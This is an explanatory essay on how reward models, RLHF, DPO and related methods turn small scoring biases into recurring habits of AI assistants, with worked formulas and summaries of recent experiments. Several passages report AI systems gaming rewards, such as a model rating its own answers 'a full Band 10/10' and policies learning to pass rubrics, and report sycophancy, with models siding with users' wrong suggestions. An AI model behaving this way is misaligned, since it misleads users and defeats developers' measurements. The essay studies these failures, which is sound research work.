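# How reward models shape the habits of AI assistants and of the models derived from them

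## What is a reward model, and how does it train an assistant?

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to return a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer, and gives higher numbers to answers people are more likely to prefer. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT use reward models because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Amazon in which a single step could require scores for 4,096 to 8,192 answers.

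A reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores can consistently favour a feature that people, on reflection, do not want rewarded. Such a preference is a *bias* of the reward model. Training moves the assistant towards answers that score well, so a bias can become a *habit* of the assistant, meaning a recurring, measurable feature of its answers that its developer did not ask for. Some assistants pad their answers or overuse a particular word. Others show *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Other developers train their own models on an assistant's answers, and those models can acquire its habits.

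In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, asked which clip looked better, and trained a reward model on the choices. The robot learned to do a backflip, although nobody had written a scoring rule for backflips. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and released ChatGPT at the end of that year. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

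### From a text predictor to preference data

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as "a predictor, not an assistant". A base model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a user's question with four more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

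Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million such examples to turn a public base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, into an assistant. They counted errors only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so the model learned to answer users rather than imitate them. This stage took about 13 days on 512 graphics processors and was the largest expense they could account for.

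SFT shows the model what an answer looks like, but not which of two decent answers is better. To teach that, developers collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. The labels come from paid raters, volunteers on public websites and, increasingly, other AI models. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb from practitioners that human labels have a lot of noise and little systematic bias, and AI labels the reverse. If the rule holds, AI labels are the riskier source of habits, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, while systematic bias does not.

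### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model has to turn these either-or choices into numbers. Developers generally start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, the one that outputs probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs a single score. They then fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

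$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula predicts that people choose A 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with preferred answer *y_w* and rejected answer *y_l*, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

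$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing, so a rater who picked the more accurate answer and one who picked the more pleasant answer contribute in the same way.

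Only the differences between scores count, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score means little on its own. Chang and colleagues ran an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on three public preference datasets. Even the rejected answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the preferred answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. The datasets differ greatly in their prompts and answer lengths, and Chang and colleagues warn against ranking them by these averages. They also note that the scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always go with a better answer.

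### Training the assistant against the scores

Once developers have a reward model, they can start reinforcement learning (RL). The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term for a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, with some answers to a prompt more likely than others. The policy writes several *rollouts* for a prompt. A rollout is an answer, with any reasoning before it, that a model generates for scoring or for use as training data. The reward model scores the rollouts, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

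A common algorithm for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each rollout's score with the scores of the other rollouts for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their adjusted values are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The algorithm makes the fourth answer more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Real groups are larger. The Chinese company Zhipu AI used 32 answers per prompt for the reasoning stage in *GLM-5* (2026).

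Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led, including into odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In words: find the policy π whose answers have the highest average reward, minus a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from, π_ref. The cost is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1 this costs 0.23 points of reward, so the change pays off only if the answer scores at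 least that much better than the alternatives. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets it roam. (Some authors put 1/β in front of the penalty, which reverses the meaning of a large β. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, do so.)

Not all developers keep this penalty. Zhipu AI dropped it from the reasoning stage of GLM-5 to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, uses a related penalty in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that compares the policy with the earlier version that generated the rollouts. This discourages large changes at each update but doesn't directly limit how far the policy can drift over a whole run.

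### Best-of-N and direct preference optimization

The simplest way to use preferences without RL is *best-of-N*, in which a model generates N answers, a reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. The selection itself doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can apply the method when a user asks a question, or they can use the selected answers for another round of SFT. In both cases, a bias in the reward model's scores affects which answers are kept.

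Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and one can turn that solution around to read off the reward from the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

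This is an *implicit* reward model. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of *r* and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. If training has so far doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 their implicit rewards differ by 0.14. That corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53%, so training continues to widen the difference. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any two language models define an implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn the first model into the second if the first were trained on it.

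So even if a developer's account mentions no reward model, the assistant may still have learned preferences and their biases. DPO remains in use. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained the models in *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then RL on checkable tasks. Chang and colleagues decided against DPO because it learns from a fixed set of answers, and they wanted the scores to apply to what their own model was currently writing.

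### Where the scores come from in 2025 and 2026

For tasks with a checkable answer, developers now generally use a program to score responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) as a method that replaces the learned reward model of RLHF with a fixed rule, which gives an answer full marks or none. The rule might check whether the final number is correct or whether code passes its tests. It gives no points for prose style or flattery, and *What Broke & Why* calls it the only kind of judge that a model cannot sweet-talk. That slightly overstates its reliability, since a program can pass weak tests without doing its job.

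Most of what people ask an assistant has no such check, so training for those requests still uses learned reward models. *Rufus-Air* describes eight stages, the last of which is RL against the Skywork model. The rewards that are hardest to game come first and the softest come last, to give the policy less time to exploit a weak score. The order isn't strictly from rules to judges, because an AI judge scores an early stage on following instructions, where the researchers thought the policy had little room to game it. The final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on the creative writing part from 38.6% to 53.0%. Another AI model judged those comparisons, so the figures are weaker evidence of what human readers would prefer.

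The same stage shows that a reward model can be useful for only a narrow range of prompts. When Chang and colleagues tried more complex prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so they went back to simpler prompts. They also had to add a length penalty by hand, because answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful. The penalty applies only to answers with a positive score, which is an odd threshold because the scores have no natural zero.

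Many developers have moved to *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict or a score. The older type outputs only a number. According to the GLM-5 team, which uses both types alongside fixed rules, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Models that output only a score are efficient and consistent, but the model being trained can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better, but their scores vary more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones.

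Developers still use human preference data. Nvidia trained its generative reward model partly on HelpSteer3 and on votes from a public website where people compare chatbots. The Chinese company StepFun trained its own, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on preference pairs, with a loss much like the Bradley–Terry loss. Generative reward models also don't always give good reasons in their written assessments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) objects that developers usually train these models only on whether the final verdict matches the label, and hope that sound reasoning follows.

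DeepSeek has gone furthest by using the policy, the model being trained, as its own generative reward model for tasks that are hard to check. This replaces reward models that output only a score, and the policy is trained to answer and to evaluate answers at the same time. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. The change also leaves investigators without a separate reward model to examine.

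An AI grader often works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model checks each criterion and a formula combines the results into one score. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One criterion is that the answer includes exactly five, which anybody can check by counting. Another is that it uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity. That judgement depends on the grader's idea of engaging language, so bias can affect it as easily as it can affect a learned score.

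In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges given the rubric preferred the model after training, while AI judges without it preferred the model from before training. This doesn't prove that people would also prefer the earlier model, but it does show that a policy can get better at passing a rubric without seeming better to a judge that hasn't seen it.

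All these accounts come from developers of open models. Chang and colleagues complain that even for open models, post-training recipes are "still reported thinly". Less information is available about the companies behind the most popular assistants, but Lambert says leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they still use it.

### What "reward signal" can mean

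Developers who publicly explain an assistant's habit often blame a "reward signal", which can mean any score used in training, whether it comes from a reward model, a rule, a user's rating or another AI acting as grader. The GLM-5 team uses the phrase for three of these at once. "RLHF" is hardly more specific. *Rufus-Air* uses it to mean RL against a learned reward model, in a stage that used the prompts from a human preference dataset but not the human labels.

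The kind of reward signal matters when looking for the cause of a habit. If a rule is at fault, an engineer can read it and rewrite it. A learned reward model has no line of text to correct, so engineers have to test it, for instance with pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. With an AI grader, the fault may lie in the rubric or in the grading model's biases, and rewriting the rubric fixes only the rubric. With user ratings, users may really have liked the habit that the developer now regrets. A statement that "a reward signal" favoured some habit is therefore evidence that training rewarded it, but not that a reward model did.

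### Distilled, derived and local models

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Lambert distinguishes an older technical sense, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, from the everyday sense of training a weaker model on text written by a stronger one. Developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trains specialist models with RL and then distils them into the final one.

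A *derived model* is a model built from another model's weights or outputs. Rufus-Air was built from both. Its weights started as Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Chang and colleagues had no teacher model of their own, but the public datasets they used for SFT contain answers by models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and OpenAI, among others. The reward model in the last stage is also a derived model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Rufus-Air's habits could in principle come from any of these models.

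A *local model* is one whose weights a person can download and run on their own hardware. Some open models are too large for this in practice. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters and would need nearly 190 gigabytes even at only four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Google's Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Christian and colleagues examined, needs less than 2 gigabytes at the same precision.

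## How does a small preference in the reward model become a habit of the assistant?

A reward model can favour a phrase so slightly that nobody comparing two answers would notice the preference, yet the assistant trained on its scores can come to use the phrase most of the time. This follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised training objective, in which a small difference in score becomes a large difference in probability.

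### From a score to a probability

Take a single prompt, so that *x* drops out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward *r(y)* is the same thing as β times the logarithm of exp(*r(y)*/β), so it can move inside the second sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

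The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is usually called exponential tilting.

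*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the inverse convention for β, so its factor is exp(β*r*). Carrying a β of 0.1 from one convention into the other makes the exponent wrong by a factor of 100.

Now suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that contains it. The phrase is equally common in good and bad answers, so only this bonus affects how often it appears after training. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the phrase appearing by e⁵, or about 148. This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 3:2, so the phrase appears in about 60% of answers.

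A bonus of 0.5 is a modest preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it means that people choose the answer with the phrase 62% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. The table gives the same calculation for other bonuses, keeping β at 0.1 and the starting share at 1%.

| Bonus | Predicted preference for the phrase, all else equal | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers after training |
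|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 148 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to β. A bonus about equal to β barely changes how often the assistant uses the phrase, while one ten times as large makes the phrase appear almost every time. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because going from 1% to 60% adds about 0.30 to the average reward and only about 0.21 to the penalty. Raising β to 0.5 would bring the phrase back down to 2.7%, but it would shrink the improvements that the developer wanted in the same way. With no penalty, as in the reasoning stage of GLM-5, the optimum for any bonus above zero is to use the phrase every time, and only the length of the run and other details of training keep the model from reaching it.

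Best-of-N has a milder effect. Suppose any answer containing the phrase beats any answer without it. If 1% of candidates contain the phrase, it appears in only about 15% of the answers selected from 16 candidates (1 − 0.99¹⁶), because the other 85% of the time no candidate contains it. Reaching 60% would take 92 candidates. The phrase can become much more common if a developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers and then selects again. If the fine-tuned model used the phrase as often as its training examples did, a second round of best-of-16 would raise its frequency from 15% to 92%.

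These calculations describe an ideal optimum for each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a phrase that scores well for one kind of request can turn up in answers to others, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did.

### Features that accompany good answers

The example assumed that the reward model likes the phrase. It doesn't have to. Let *f* be 1 for answers with some feature and 0 for the rest, so that its average is the feature's share of answers. Tilting changes that share by

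$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(f,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. A feature grows if it tends to occur in answers that score well, for whatever reason.

If half of the answers to a prompt are accurate, the reward model might score them 0.3 higher than the others. Suppose a phrase appears in 3% of the accurate answers and 1% of the inaccurate ones, and the reward model ignores it. At β = 0.1, training raises the share of accurate answers from 50% to 95%, which raises the phrase's frequency from 2% to 2.9%. It can't exceed 3%, its frequency among the accurate answers. On this calculation, appearing more often in accurate answers is a poor explanation for a habit that went from rare to constant.

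In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same relationship for each step of training, not only for the final optimum. The change in a feature's average level equals the feature's covariance with ω, an answer's new probability divided by its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. For a feature that can be measured directly from the text, the equation is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. An experiment can show whether a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance.

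The first test used an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that earned the reward and a trait that earned nothing but could correlate with quality. The trait increased when the correlation was positive and decreased when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in every run.

For their test with a language model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is very small, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. The prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." Only the correct answer earned a reward, and the hint was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the researchers gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Estimates from the Price equation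 closely matched the measured change.

Soubki and colleagues call this sycophancy that nobody rewarded. That is literally true, but copying the hint was itself a way to earn the reward, because following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. This may also be why the habit went so far past the ceiling in the calculation above. The calculation assumes that the policy can favour accurate answers directly, but a model that can't do the sums has to favour something else.

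The larger laboratories are also interested in measuring how training produces traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change the ones that produce unwanted traits.

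### What the policy happens to sample

Tilting multiplies probabilities that are already there. Soubki and colleagues point out that a trait can't grow if no answer shows it, however well it would score. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether training samples the trait at all. Take a phrase that appears once in a million answers and would earn a bonus of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy uses it 77% of the time, but a run the size of the hint experiment, with 12,800 rollouts, has only about a 1% chance of producing it even once. By contrast, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL with more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks, enough to produce the phrase about a hundred times.

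Luck also affects what happens to a phrase once it appears. GRPO gives each answer a single adjusted score, which applies to every word in it. If a rare phrase first turns up in an unusually good answer, training makes the policy more likely to use that phrase again, along with everything else in the answer. These accidents should roughly cancel over thousands of appearances, but they may not over five or six.

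An experiment from October 2026 gives some idea of how much two runs can differ by chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times. Every run used the same 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself, in the same order, with 16 rollouts per prompt. After each answer, the model had to rate itself from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and GRPO used that rating as the reward. In half of the runs, the model was only asked for a rating. In the other half, it was also told that it was in training and could use the rating to shape itself.

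All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba and always denied having feelings. After training, the identities it claimed ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and some versions claimed human-like feelings. Others wrote as a Party loyalist or in incoherent strings of hyphenated words. One habit was to announce that the answer was "a full Band 10/10", which is a nearly pure example of reward hacking.

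Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models also answer yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious may mean very little. The scores were probably a weak guide from the start. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade its answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were a 9. If most scores in a group are the same, the few that differ determine what training reinforces.

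The set-up also has a feedback loop, because the grader and the policy are the same network. If the policy drifts during training, the grading standard drifts too. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper on models that learn reasoning from their own judgements, describes a similar failure, in which a confidently wrong model rewards and reinforces its own mistake. A separate reward model with fixed weights would keep the standard constant, and I would expect less variety between runs. DeepSeek's method is closer to Zhong's because it also uses the policy as its own grader, although DeepSeek trains the policy to grade as well.

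The starting model also limits the variety of outcomes. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes RL that rewarded two models for not identifying themselves as language models, without specifying who they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B became the same character, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B's characters varied more, though most were rural, working-class Americans. Training seems to settle by chance on one of the behaviors a model was already inclined to produce, and some models have a wider range of these than others.

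### Over-optimisation

A reward model has many small errors, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will exploit more and more of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this affects the quality of answers. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold-standard" reward model labelled pairs of answers instead. A second reward model (the proxy) learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the proxy. The gold-standard model's scores then showed whether the answers were actually improving.

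At first they were. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. By the first formula, all the improvement is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A developer who watches only the proxy score will not see this loss.

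In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The RL formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

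The other extension concerns the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues varied without finding a clean rule. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model of selection. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true quality is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among answers and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where *K* equals log(*pM*), the data can't support further optimisation. More data moves that point, but slowly, because the limit grows with the logarithm.

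To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to log *M* explained 99.0% and growth in proportion to *M* explained 57.1%. It is therefore safer to conclude that the score grows slowly than to rely on the exact formula. They also selected from or reweighted 8,192 ready-made answers per prompt instead of training policies.

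Neither set of gold-model experiments covers the case where the people who label the data share a bias. The gold model provides both the labels and the final scores, so anything it wrongly scores highly counts as good. The proxy's mistakes come from limited data, limited capacity or random noise. If human raters consistently prefer flattery, a reward model trained on more of their labels learns that preference more accurately.

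Stopping at the peak does not prevent habits either, because a phrase can spread while the answers are still improving overall. The total KL divergence is a poor guide to how far the phrase has spread. The tilted policy that uses the phrase in 60% of answers has a divergence of 2.09, while best-of-16 uses it in at most 15% and has a divergence of 1.84, by the standard formula log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. Rafailov and colleagues found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit may therefore favour the kind of shallow habit that users notice.

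### Does a reward model's bias reach the policy?

The calculations predict that a small preference in the reward model should become a habit of the assistant. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues tested this in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) by adding a known bias to preference data and tracking it through to the trained model.

The researchers asked a model to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. They flipped each anti-stereotype preference label with probability *q*, and raised *q* in steps. They trained ordinary neural reward models on the labels, used each one to select answers, and trained a policy on the selected answers with SFT. A policy that ignored names would match the stereotype 50% of the time.

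As *q* rose, the trained GPT-OSS 20B models gave substantially more stereotyped job advice. They also gave more stereotyped film recommendations, although film recommendations weren't part of the training. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B behaved similarly. Because the researchers controlled the amount of bias in the labels, these results are much stronger evidence of causation than finding the same bias in a released assistant and its reward model.

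They repeated the test with a reward built from a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 had turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria. The experiments used 89 of them, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Under this reward, the share of stereotyped advice barely changed as *q* rose. The discrimination criterion measures whether a model treats two people differently but not which gender benefits, so no weight on it can reward a stereotype directly. The bias could still get in through other criteria that correlate with it, but little of it did.

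The researchers used the same rubric to change one preference and leave the rest alone. They kept the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure fixed, and raised the weight on conservative argument while lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. All three models moved to the right as the weight on conservative argument increased, including on political topics they had not trained on. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range the researchers found among existing models.

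All of these policies learned from answers selected from a fixed pool (best-of-N followed by SFT). In RL, the policy writes new answers in response to the scores, so it could amplify a bias further or find ways around a rubric. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

They also found a bias they had not planted. When they fitted the rubric's weights to Gemma's own rankings of answers, sycophancy received a positive weight, even though Gemma had ranked the answers under a constitution that discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Penalising sycophancy greatly reduced the difference between a model's ratings of the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. Some difference remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes. If it gives a flattering answer a low score for sycophancy, the reward will favour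 that answer even under a heavy penalty.

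## What do reward models reward by mistake, and where do these preferences come from?

Gaebler and colleagues knew which bias to look for because they had planted it. Researchers studying a reward model that someone else trained have to infer what it rewards from its scores. Ordinary answers are poor evidence because, if long ones score well, the model may be rewarding length itself, or the long answers may contain more of what users asked for.

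Researchers therefore compare pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's preference for a feature *A* as the average difference in score

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\,\big]$$

over many prompts and pairs. A positive value means that the reward model likes the feature, which may be perfectly reasonable. To call the preference a bias, one needs a second standard. Wang and colleagues use an AI judge, and count a feature as a bias if *R(A)* is above zero and the judge picks the answer with the feature less than half the time. Other researchers have used people's votes, or questions with known right answers.

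Language models usually write the pairs, and a model that adds jargon to an answer may also tidy the grammar or make the answer longer. Wang and colleagues use rewriting models from three companies, since all three are less likely to make the same accidental change. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions with each other, so that both include whatever else the rewriter tends to change.

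### Five reward models on questions with right answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, mostly on questions with a known answer. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. One of these, listed as Skywork-Qwen-8B in the table below, is the model Chang and colleagues used to train Rufus-Air. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

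Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models often score agreement with the user above a correct answer. This may be reasonable when a reward model can't identify the correct answer, so Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy using only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and had the model score the options again.

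| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally the middle column would be 0% and the last column 100%. The Allen Institute's model almost always follows a right suggestion and follows a wrong one more than half the time, which looks like deference to the user. DeBERTa's result is harder to interpret, because it follows right suggestions no more often than wrong ones, even though it had ranked the right answer first on all of these questions. The extra text may just be disrupting its scores. The rows also cover different questions, because each reward model got a different set of questions right, so I wouldn't make much of small differences between them.

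A second test added a hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", to otherwise identical answers. A reasonable reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Training an assistant on these scores would teach it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

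The researchers also attached labels of low, medium or high confidence to right answers, to test whether the reward models favoured high confidence mainly on questions they could answer themselves. The rank correlation was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35. It was 0.18 for the Rufus-Air reward model and about zero for DeBERTa.

Reward models used to prefer longer answers, but some newer ones have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer with either a normal right answer, averaging 171 words, or a padded one, averaging 477. DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing the normal right answer over the wrong one, but it often chose the padded right answer. Several of the newer models were more likely to reject a right answer if it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length, and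 seem to have overcorrected.

But one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gives somewhat higher scores to longer answers across RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. The rank correlation between length and score is 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of those longer answers may deserve their higher scores. A developer who reads that a reward model is "length-neutral" should ask which prompts and what kind of extra length the test used.

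Fein and colleagues also found that every reward model they tested favoured some positions in a list of multiple-choice options, by 2% to 28%. This matters less for a chat assistant, but the preference is clearly unintended.

The last experiment tested whether reward scores depend on which model an answer sounds like. It used ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to measure how predictable 4,800 answers from 24 language models were. An answer sounds like Qwen if it is more predictable to a Qwen model than to the other models. The correlations with reward were weak, with an average absolute value of about 0.1. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variance in how the reward models rank answers. The answers were not matched pairs, so part of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality between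 the models that wrote them.

### Searching for biases nobody thought of

All of these tests check for a bias that researchers already suspected. Wang and colleagues tried to find biases without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They studied Skywork-Llama-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time.

The researchers chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and questions about events that never happened, and had a language model write user prompts for each. Several open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model read the scored answers and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions didn't mention reward model biases, because it might otherwise have repeated well-known ones.

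The researchers then tested each proposal on rewritten pairs. They kept the features that best combined high reward with low approval from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked a language model for variations on these features and repeated the process.

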